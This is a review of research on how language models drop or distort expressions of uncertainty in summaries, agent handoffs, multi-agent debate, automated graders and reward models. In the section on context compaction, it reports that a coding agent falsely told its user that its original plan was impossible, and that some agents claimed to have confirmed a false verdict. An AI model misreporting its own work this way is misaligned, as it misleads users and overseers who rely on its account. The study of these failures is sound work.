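Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that the word "accurate" doesn't specify what to preserve. A summary can have every name and number right and still leave out "in this trial" or "possibly". An instruction to keep the original degree of certainty refers directly to what tends to get lost.

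Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". The first two reduced distortion, but the paraphrases still tended to sound more certain than the originals. Increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced only after they added the third. With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news.

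With an explicit request, the errors no longer leaned toward overstatement on average, but about 40% of the sentences were still distorted. In paraphrases, upward shifts fell from 26.7% to 19.4% of sentences and downward shifts from 23.9% to 20.7%. This balance is of little use to someone reading a single text, because an overstated claim about one treatment doesn't cancel out an understated claim about another.

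The guarded prompt in the clinical study had a similar partial effect, but it also included instructions to add nothing and to stay close to the original level of detail. The improvement may have come as much from those instructions as from the one about uncertain statements. It was much larger in summaries for clinicians than in versions for patients, perhaps because it is hard to qualify claims carefully in simple language.

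The study of scientific summaries measured how widely a claim applies, not how certain it sounds, so it isn't a direct test of hedging. "This drug may help young people with diabetes" is hedged, yet it's broader than a statement about the patients in one trial. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the overbroad claims contained words such as "may" and "suggests". A model could therefore keep every hedge, as instructed, and still overstate what a study found.

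The studies also disagree about whether less random word choice helps, so a low temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) isn't a dependable way to protect hedges. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. But in experiments by Belem and colleagues, making the models always choose the most probable next word increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%. The results may differ because the most probable wording stays close to the source in scope but replaces an unusual hedge with a common, firmer phrase.

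Failure to recognise hedges doesn't fully explain why models drop them. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one claim at a time and asked how certain the writer was, it chose the right level out of five for 78.4% of claims. It was best at recognising plain negations and worst at "possible". Since it does better when certainty is its only task, a separate check that compares each claim in the summary with the source might catch errors that a longer prompt would not. Belem and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a program rejects rewritings that change the certainty, but neither group has tested this approach.

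### Which hedges survive

Conversational hedges seem especially likely to disappear. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied summaries of 74 long Japanese videos about health. They separated conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", from formal ones, such as "it is considered that". Conversational hedges fell from about 5% of words to 0.9% in the summaries, while formal hedges became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries read more like written explanations rather than simply sounding surer.

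Some of the lost words expressed little doubt. The list of conversational hedges includes "nanka", roughly "kind of", which speakers often use as a filler. But "I wonder if this cures cancer" expresses real doubt in casual words, and a summariser that discards casual language may remove that doubt.

The change in style may affect software that reads the summaries. Wake and colleagues had another model classify each video as medically sound or misleading. It classified 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. It also classified more of the 10 sound videos correctly from the summaries (8 instead of 4), so part of the change was that it became more likely to classify any video as sound. The summaries had lost emotional language and personal detail as well as hedges, so the experiment can't show how much the missing hedges contributed.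 Both models were small, and the summariser, from the Qwen2 family, was already old.

Position in the story may matter as well as style. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through their chain of 100 steps, and it shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city survived in every run, and the cost usually did too, but half of the hedges were gone after one step.

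That figure rests on only two hedges. One was a councilman's argument that the budget was "likely to increase", and the other was a statement that the mayor "acknowledged concerns". Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the loss as tentative claims turning into firm ones. But the claims they tracked in the article disappeared just as fast as the hedges, so the model may often have deleted the councilman's whole argument instead of making it sound certain. Either way, readers at the end of the chain would learn the project's cost but not that someone expected it to rise.

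The examples that Belem and colleagues print also suggest, though they are too few to prove it, that models keep familiar hedges more often than less familiar ones. A model kept "likely" when it reworded a sentence saying that some research sites were "likely similar" to hundreds of others, where the word directly modifies the main claim. But an X-ray report's statement that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper limit of normal, became "The heart is a normal size." Similarly, a group of researchers had written that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first convincing demonstration of a result, and this became "a notable breakthrough" in the rewritten version.

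### Whether people do any better

People also drop hedges when they retell research. According to Belem and colleagues, earlier studies of press releases, news and social media found that people inflate around 30% of scientific findings. Those studies used different methods, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the distortion rates for models.

The 397 scientific findings were already paired with news sentences written by people, which allow a closer comparison. The same judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions. But the models were rewriting one isolated sentence, while the journalists may have read the whole paper or spoken to its authors, and had other sentences in which to express doubt. The researchers had also kept only pairs in which the news sentence closely matched the finding, which probably removed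 some of the journalists' worst exaggerations.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbots with experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to have broad conclusions, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the chatbots' summaries as for the experts'. The experts know their field and write for colleagues who will notice an overstatement, whereas a university press office has more reason to exaggerate. A model may therefore be a poor replacement for a specialist editor but no worse than some press releases.

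## What AI agents do with another model's doubt

An agent often acts on another model's output, for instance by booking an appointment or running a command. If the first model was unsure, the agent can go wrong in two ways. It may never receive the doubt, because the message has no place for it or because an earlier rewrite removed it. This calls for a different message. The agent may also receive the doubt but act no differently, which calls for different training or a rule that forces a check.

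### How a data field hides a near-tie

Suppose a model reads referral letters and fills in one field, the clinic, for an agent that books appointments. For one letter, the model gives cardiology a probability of 99% and the chest clinic 1%. For another, it gives cardiology 51% and the chest clinic 49%. Both letters produce the same record:

```json
{"clinic": "cardiology"}
```

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 letters are like the first and 100 are like the second, and that the probabilities are well calibrated. The model will choose the wrong clinic for about 9 of the 900 and 49 of the 100, an error rate of 5.8%. As before, a check takes 5 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 60, so checking saves time only when the chance of error is above 8.3%. An agent that sees only the field should therefore book all 1,000 appointments without checking, and the 58 errors will waste 3,480 minutes. If the record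 also included the probability, the agent could spend 500 minutes checking the 100 near-ties and lose 540 to the other 9 errors. The total would be 1,040 minutes, which is 2,440 fewer than without the probability.

Most messages between components work like this field, because software needs one definite value to run. A search engine needs a query, and a tool call needs the name of a tool and its inputs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the format as a function Φ that turns a set of probabilities into a single choice. Different probabilities can give the same result:

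$$\Phi(0.99,\ 0.01) = \Phi(0.51,\ 0.49) = \text{cardiology}.$$

Entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly, measures the loss. The first letter has an entropy of 0.08 bits and the second has almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The finished record has an entropy of zero in both cases.

### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues argue that, besides omitting the doubt, the format can lead the next component to rely too much on a shaky decision, because a complete tool call looks ready to run and a filled-in field looks validated. They call this confidence laundering. The receiving model can still check for signs of trouble, such as a weak search result, but it can't recover the alternatives that the first model nearly chose. They conclude that a handoff should include part of the first model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally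 before producing each word.

The first part of the argument, that a single value can't show how close the decision was, is true by definition. The claim that models trust a clean format too much needs evidence, and the paper's main experiment doesn't test it. The researchers gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, questions from the HotpotQA dataset that require combining facts from several sources. The model wrote a web search, read the results and answered, going through this process 20 times per question. The researchers labelled a question uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. They then tested how well a second component could predict this label from the answer alone, or from the answer plus a score, a written description of the doubt, or information from the hidden states. The hidden states gave the best predictions.

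This shows that doubt could be recovered, but not that an agent would make better decisions with it. It also doesn't show that a single number is too little to convey doubt. The researchers made the label by applying a cut-off to one number, the entropy of the 20 answers. Passing on that number would have reproduced the label perfectly, although computing it takes 20 runs. The result therefore depends on which score the researchers passed on. The instructions also told the model to "still provide the best answer" if the evidence was incomplete or conflicting, and the format had no line for doubt. A different instruction might remove at least some of the loss.

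Shi and colleagues also report that every model they compared was less overconfident about upstream output when it came with an uncertainty signal. This finding is closer to a test of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the models became better at telling good output from bad.

### Scores, words and hidden states

A score would be enough for the booking agent, and scores work between models from different companies. Unlike a score, words can identify the problem. An agent given "The letter mentions both chest pain and a chronic cough" can work out what to ask the referring doctor, while "51%" could equally mean that the scan was illegible. People can also read the words later when they investigate a mistake. Shi and colleagues accept that scores and text remain useful when the risk is simple or easy to describe. They also acknowledge that hidden states are harder to interpret and that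 using them requires access to the model's internals and compatible components.

Scores have a weakness in long tasks, because the reliability of each step doesn't determine the reliability of the whole. If an agent takes ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 95% of its runs without error if the same runs go wrong at every step, and fewer if different runs go wrong at different steps. Its confidence in each step can be equally well calibrated in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field. They also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a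 baseline that used only the step number.

The team behind *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* later built a carrier made of hidden states, which they describe in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The first model passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and some of its internal representation. When new evidence arrives, a small trained program revises the weights. In its simplest form, the update is

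$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i^{\text{old}} \times e^{\rho_i},$$

where $\rho_i$ is how strongly the evidence favours answer *i*. Suppose a test result gives the chest clinic a value of 0.5 and cardiology 0. A 51/49 choice for cardiology becomes 39/61 and flips, while a 99/1 choice becomes 98.4/1.6 and stands. An agent that received only the word "cardiology" couldn't make this distinction.

The researchers tested LProp with two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. It gave better final answers than four other methods in all eight combinations of model and question set, but the margins varied widely. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 83.1% on a set of yes-or-no questions, against 78.7% for the next best method, but only 89.5% against 89.2% on mathematics. It also corrected more inherited errors than versions that passed on only the probabilities or only a 128-token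 text summary.

These results are stronger evidence than the earlier experiment because they measure how many answers were corrected. They don't show that text is generally a poor way to convey doubt, since a short summary may leave out the detail that matters. LProp also needs training for each model it works with, so it can't pass doubt between commercial models available only through a text interface.

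### Where doubt disappears, and when to check

A system can lose doubt at several points, which *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies by who or what uses the doubt. Its example is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. Someone asks whether they can approve a laptop for a contractor under the travel budget, and the assistant finds rules about employees but very little about contractors.

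| Where the doubt is used | Form it takes in the example | What happens if it goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Within one request to the model | The model's internal confidence in its draft | No other component can act on it |
| Between components | A record that the search found too little about contractors | The software can search again, but the staff member sees no warning |
| Outside the software | A warning that recommends human review | This person can get help, but managers don't learn that contractor questions often cause trouble |

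Later steps can't recover doubt that an earlier step discarded. For example, an auditor can't find a low confidence score in the records if the software dropped it before writing them. An agent may also need to change what the doubt refers to, depending on who receives it. A program can decide whether to search again from the model's low confidence in its draft, but a staff member needs to know that the policy may not cover contractors.

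Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, found that timing matters for errors too. They studied a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst computed changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into prose, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false numbers after the first step, across 140 questions.

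In one case, the Researcher's figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst used it to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributed the rise to supply-chain trouble, and the Reviewer approved the report. Singh and Pawar describe an error as passing through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative and an invisible error. They placed an automatic check at each handoff to compare the numbers with reference figures. They treated the share of errors the check missed as the rate at which errors pass to the next state.

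| Handoff | Change of state | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | Raw fact to derived figure | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to Writer | Derived figure to narrative | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to Reviewer | Narrative to invisible | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Singh and Pawar multiply the rates at which the three checks miss errors and predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but the measured figure was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to numbers that agents had reformatted. But multiplication also assumes that later checks catch their usual share of the errors that earlier ones missed. If they had, the three checks together would have caught 89.4% of errors, but they caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone. The checks mostly caught the same errors, so their individual rates are a poor basis for predicting how many errors would survive a longer chain.

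With no checks, 60.7% of the false numbers reached the final report. A single check at the end lowered this to 58.4%, and checks at every handoff lowered it to 16.2%. This contrast exaggerates the importance of timing, because the final check could only detect errors, while the handoff checks sent corrections to the next agent. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without access to the filings, spotted 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's text and 50.9% in the Reviewer's, which is firmer evidence that late checks are harder.

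None of the false numbers carried a hedge, so the experiment measures how errors pass between agents but not whether expressions of doubt do. It still suggests that doubt is most useful close to where it arises. An Analyst who reads "$71.2 billion, unconfirmed" can look up that figure, while a Reviewer who reads that the company "may have faced" higher costs would have to work back through the calculation to find out what was unconfirmed.

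### When an agent inherits its own shortened history

An agent also hands work over to itself. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software replaces the agent's history with something shorter, a step called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a coding session in which compaction went wrong. The user, played by another AI model, had complained that text copied from the terminal with the mouse contained unwanted line breaks and spaces. The agent, which used the model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to intercept the program's own copy function and clean the text, and decided to build it. After the first compaction, the agent instead built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

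Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and counted the runs in which the agent carried out its original plan:

| Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| TC without its explanatory text | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 (37%) |
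| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 (34%) |

TC, short for transparent-compact-pi, keeps every message between the user and the agent, in order, but removes tool call results and the agent's private reasoning. It tells the agent what is missing and how to look it up, and warns it to distinguish earlier claims from evidence. The third-party program pi-vcc keeps the recent part of the session and reduces the rest to a digest.

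Removing TC's explanatory text, including the warning about earlier claims, made no significant difference (p = 0.18), but with 35 runs in each group, the test could detect only a large effect. The text did seem to change what the agents looked up. With it, 8 of 37 searches of the old history concerned the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without it. The experiment also removed all the explanations together, so it can't isolate the effect of labelling old statements as unverified.

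Woolford and Suzuki built TC, so they had a reason to want it to win. They reduced the risk of bias by registering their predictions in advance and having AI graders score the code without knowing which method had produced it. A larger limitation is that all the runs started from one moment in one session, chosen because compaction had already caused a failure there. In a follow-up with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the version of TC without access to reasoning kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while the model's own summary kept it in none, but that test started from the same moment.

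The summaries show how a false verdict can gain authority. Of the 35 that Qwen wrote, 26 stated flatly that the agent couldn't intercept the copy function, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then said they had confirmed this verdict themselves. That resembles confidence laundering, but it isn't clear that it made the Qwen runs fail, because the verdict in the summary had no clear link with the outcome and several agents overturned a strongly negative one.

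Doubt alone did not make a run fail. Six of the 15 agents with a complete history raised the same kinds of doubt that ended most of the failed runs, for example that the copy function would be hard to intercept. Their history also contained the reasoning that had settled those doubts, and all six went back to the plan. Agents whose history had been compacted often had to work through the doubts again and reached a different answer. A handoff therefore needs to record which doubts the agent has already resolved, as well as those still open.

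Agents could also be selective about what they doubted. Twelve of the 35 agents that worked from a summary questioned a particular claim in it and checked it. The claim was almost always about trailing spaces, and a quick test could settle it.

### Whether agents weigh one another's confidence

Multi-agent debate is a convenient way to study how models respond to doubt that reaches them. Several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. If they also state their confidence as a number, an unsure agent could defer to a surer one. This works only if the numbers tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones and the agents take them into account.

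The confidence scores that models state often carry very little information. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions. Before any debate, the copies stated an average confidence of 99.5 out of 100 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Ministral model's stated confidence averaged 98.1 in debates on hard arithmetic problems, but 14.4% of its answers were right. With two of the three models in that study, all the agents in more than half of the teams stated the same number, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decided the order when their answers were sorted by confidence.

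Debate can make agents more overconfident. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by 5.5 points during debates that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points during those that ended with a wrong one, where it finished near 90%. An agent that joined at the end would see a confident-sounding group and couldn't tell that the confidence came from the discussion rather than new evidence.

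Agents, like human readers, are sensible to ignore such uninformative numbers, and doing so doesn't prove that they can't use doubt. Hao and colleagues didn't test whether they can, because their agents saw one another's answers and sometimes the reasoning, but never the confidence. Some designers explicitly tell agents to consider the scores. The instructions in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tell them in capital letters to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION" to the scores and explain that a low one may indicate uncertainty. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes another option in its review of earlier methods, which is to use the score to decide whether to hold a debate at all. A program can apply that rule without any model having to interpret the doubt.

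### Training agents to express and use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to teach both skills. They start from a simplified mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a tally of votes, and each answer the agent reads adds one vote. Suppose the tally is 4 votes for the right answer and 6 for a wrong one, so the agent's belief in the right answer is 40%. It then reads five answers from other agents that are also 40% likely to be right. On average, 2 of those answers are right and 3 are wrong, which makes the new belief 6 out of 15, still 40%. Debate in this model therefore doesn't bring agents closer to the truth on average.

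Confidence can change this if each answer counts in proportion to it. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the belief becomes

$$\frac{4 + 2 \times 0.8}{10 + 2 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.5} = \frac{5.6}{13.1} \approx 42.7\%,$$

and it can keep rising over further rounds. With the averages from GPT-4o, 0.995 and 0.972, the same calculation gives 40.2%. Using the numbers properly would therefore achieve almost nothing unless the agents first learned to state better ones.

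Zhu and colleagues trained two older models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. The training rewarded correct answers after reading the others' answers and scores, as well as scores that matched whether the answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a simple majority vote without discussion, for ordinary debate, and for debate after this training:

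| Questions | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Qwen: trained | Llama: vote | Llama: debate | Llama: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.7 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.8 | 72.7 | 81.0 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 76.2 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.4 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
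| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.5 | 33.9 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 88.2 |

The trained agents beat ordinary debate on every set, but their lead over a simple vote was usually under 2 points. The larger leads, such as 6.2 points for Llama on GPQA, came mainly on two sets that the researchers hadn't used in training. This suggests the agents learned something more general than the answers to familiar kinds of question.

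Some of the gain may come from training the agents to choose well among answers, with or without confidence. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained another version without the reward for confidence. Both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers. The version with confidence did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, by between 0.1 and 5.2 points. Confidence therefore seems to help, but the results don't show whether this is because agents respond to one another's scores or because learning to judge their own answers makes them more careful. Shuffling the scores among the answers would help to separate these explanations, because accuracy should fall if agents use the scores.

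### Hedged sentences, documents and tool results

An agent at work is more likely to meet doubt in a sentence, such as "this setting may have changed in the latest version", than as a score from 0 to 10. The debate studies don't test such hedges, but Hao and colleagues did vary how another agent presented a wrong answer. They assigned each model the correct answer as its own earlier answer, showed it one peer's wrong answer, and counted how often it switched. There were 500 cases, which the researchers chose because GPT-4o had seemed especially likely to be misled in them:

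| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Claiming that the answer was correct left the rate almost unchanged for GPT-4o but raised it by 14 points for Qwen3-Plus, so the effect of expressed certainty seems to depend on the receiving model. These figures can't show how much any of the models would discount "I'm not sure", because the effect of a hedge may not be equal and opposite to that of a confident claim.

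Plausible reasoning misled all three models more than a bare answer did, although it also made the message longer. GPT-4o switched more often after reading text that only sounded like reasoning. A persuasive explanation might outweigh the hedge that comes with it, much as long explanations partly offset a hedge's effect on people's confidence.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the same document or tool result with and without a hedge, and recording whether it acts, looks for a second source or asks the user. The test would need to include both true and false hedged claims and vary the effort required to check them, since ignoring a hedge is sometimes correct.

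## How automated graders and training rewards treat hedges

An automated grader scores another model's output, and developers use the scores to rank models and train new ones. If a grader takes points off for "I'm not sure, but", training on its scores teaches models to drop the phrase, so people who use those models don't see the hedge.

### Three ways to grade a hedged answer

Suppose a model is asked when a film came out. The right answer is 1994, and the model writes "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1994".

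An answer extractor keeps only the final answer, such as "1994", so a hedge around it neither gains nor loses points. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a language model copies the final answer and the stated confidence into separate fields, or writes "ABSTAIN" if there is no answer. The confidence is still available for analysis, but the grader compares only the answer with the correct one.

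An LLM judge reads the whole sentence, and the hedge may change its verdict even if its instructions mention only correctness.

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tended to choose unhedged answers, the reward model will probably score "It was 1994" higher than "I think it was 1994".

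### What hedges did to judges' verdicts

The best-known test of LLM judges is EMBER, a set of examples from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or certainty, such as "I am confident that", to the answers without changing their content. People then checked and corrected the edited answers. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer. In a second task, with 823 examples, the judge had to choose which of two responses to an instruction was correct.

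The first three columns of figures show how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers. The last two show how often each judge picked the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | No phrase added | Certainty added | Doubt added | Pair, no phrase added | Pair, doubt added to the correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
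| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Stronger judges were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many correct answers that contained a hedge. Hedges also made it reject more of GPT-4's wrong answers, but the change was smaller, with acceptance falling from 17.9% to 11.4%. Some of the added phrases may have looked like refusals. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably take as declining to answer.

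Human graders, by contrast, were about equally accurate with or without the added phrases. Three groups of three people graded the same 100 answers, with each group seeing a different version. Their accuracy was 87.3% when the answers had no added phrase, 87.3% when the phrase expressed certainty, and 87.0% when it expressed doubt.

The researchers also tested whether hedges could reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added doubt to its answers. This drop is much larger than the one in the table, perhaps because both answers could be right in this test, so the judge could choose between them based on the hedge. Preferring the plain answer can be reasonable in that case. If the sum is easy, "5,000 milliseconds" is a better reply than "5,000 milliseconds, but I'm not completely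 certain". The judge makes a mistake when it prefers a wrong answer because the correct one is hedged.

Evidence on newer judges is less direct. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports how strongly attributes of an answer are associated with judges' preferences. Assertiveness (0.149) and qualification (0.146) have similar positive associations, and acknowledging limitations has a weaker one (0.085), so these judges don't seem to mark down every caveat. But depth, elaboration and humour also have positive associations, possibly because fuller answers have more of each attribute. The figures don't measure how adding a hedge to an answer would change a judge's preference.

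### Where the reluctance to hedge comes from

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the problem back to training. They gave nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 exam questions. Only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt with an ordinary prompt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for it. Across all the prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The certain answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, so the models could give useful signals but rarely did unless asked.

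Zhou and colleagues found that models expressed doubt more often than certainty before RLHF, and certainty more often than doubt after it. They then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. It gave plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

The human choices behind that reward model were much less lopsided. In the preference data, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. If each comparison contributed one text to each group, people chose a hedged text about

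$$\frac{4.47}{4.47 + 5.02} \approx 47\%$$

of the time. Part of this small gap may reflect quality, because a model is more likely to hedge when it knows less.

Training models to sound sure may do lasting damage. In a 50-question trivia game with feedback after each question, Zhou and colleagues gave one group of 25 people an assistant that sounded certain about five wrong answers early on. Another group's assistant sounded doubtful about five right answers. Both assistants then sounded certain when right and doubtful when wrong. In these later rounds, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second group 98%. The first group also began to rely more on hedged answers, although every hedged answer in its game was wrong.

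Later work on preference data found more mixed results. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict people's choices after allowing for length. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which Zhou and colleagues also used, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected a question were 14 points less likely to be chosen. Hedging doesn't account for the whole drop, because the feature also includes evasion. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. But in another dataset, Community Alignment, people were slightly more likely to choose answers that depended on the user's circumstances, and in PRISM they were 8 points less likely to choose answers with definitive opinions. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers where they could, so the results apply more to advice and opinions than to facts.

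### Reward models in 2026

A more controlled test shows that reward models still penalise hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared the reward model from the earlier study, which they call DeBERTa, with four newer ones. They wrote each answer as "The answer is X" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A capable reward model should rank unhedged right answers highest, followed by hedged right, hedged wrong and unhedged wrong answers.

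The percentages below are averages over four sets of questions:

| Reward model | Prefers a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one | Drop caused by the hedge | Prefers a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 points | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 30.6 points | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 23.1 points | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 22.6 points | 26% |
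| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 27.1 points | 5% |

Three of the five models scored the unhedged wrong answer higher than the hedged right one more than half the time. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped the least, but it was close to chance even without hedges, so DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose.

Fein and colleagues also found a partial fix. They compared the reward models' internal representations of hedged and unhedged answers, averaged the difference, and removed that component before the final score. The drop caused by a hedge shrank to within 4 points of zero for every model. The corrected models generally favoured the unhedged version of an answer on questions they had ranked correctly, and more often favoured the hedged version on the others. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so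 it's unknown whether that would produce better hedges.

The bias may also affect methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study that found that a model trained this way favored high-certainty answers.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A grader can discourage honesty through its points system even if it isn't biased against hedges. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines the usual system, which gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Training or selecting models by this score therefore favors those that always guess.

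A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the guess earns less than "I don't know" when

$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times k < 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k > 0.25.$$

More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer makes it worth answering only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The paper proposes stating the threshold in the test's instructions so models can decide when to answer.

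Such penalties are rare in the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives results for two models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
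| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above roughly 0.04 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5 thinking mini ahead. With a penalty of 0.25 points, GPT-5 thinking mini would score 15.5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about 5.3. The models might have answered differently if they had known about a penalty.

### Why a hedged answer isn't an abstention

If a grader extracts the answer from each response and deducts 0.25 points when it is wrong, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1994" scores exactly the same as "It was 1994". Both earn 1 point if the date is right and lose 0.25 if it is wrong. "I don't know" contains no answer to mark. The penalty therefore teaches a model when to answer, but does not reward it for expressing doubt in the answers it gives.

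If a judge marks down hedged answers, training on its scores would reward a model for sounding more sure. As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no hedge and 73.7% when they had one. At those rates, a model would have 19 fewer answers accepted for every 100 correct answers it hedged.

Readers may lose useful information if models learn to abstain instead. A hedged release date gives someone a starting point for looking it up, while "I don't know" does not. The paper acknowledges that models can also show doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions, but it analyzes only the choice between answering and abstaining.

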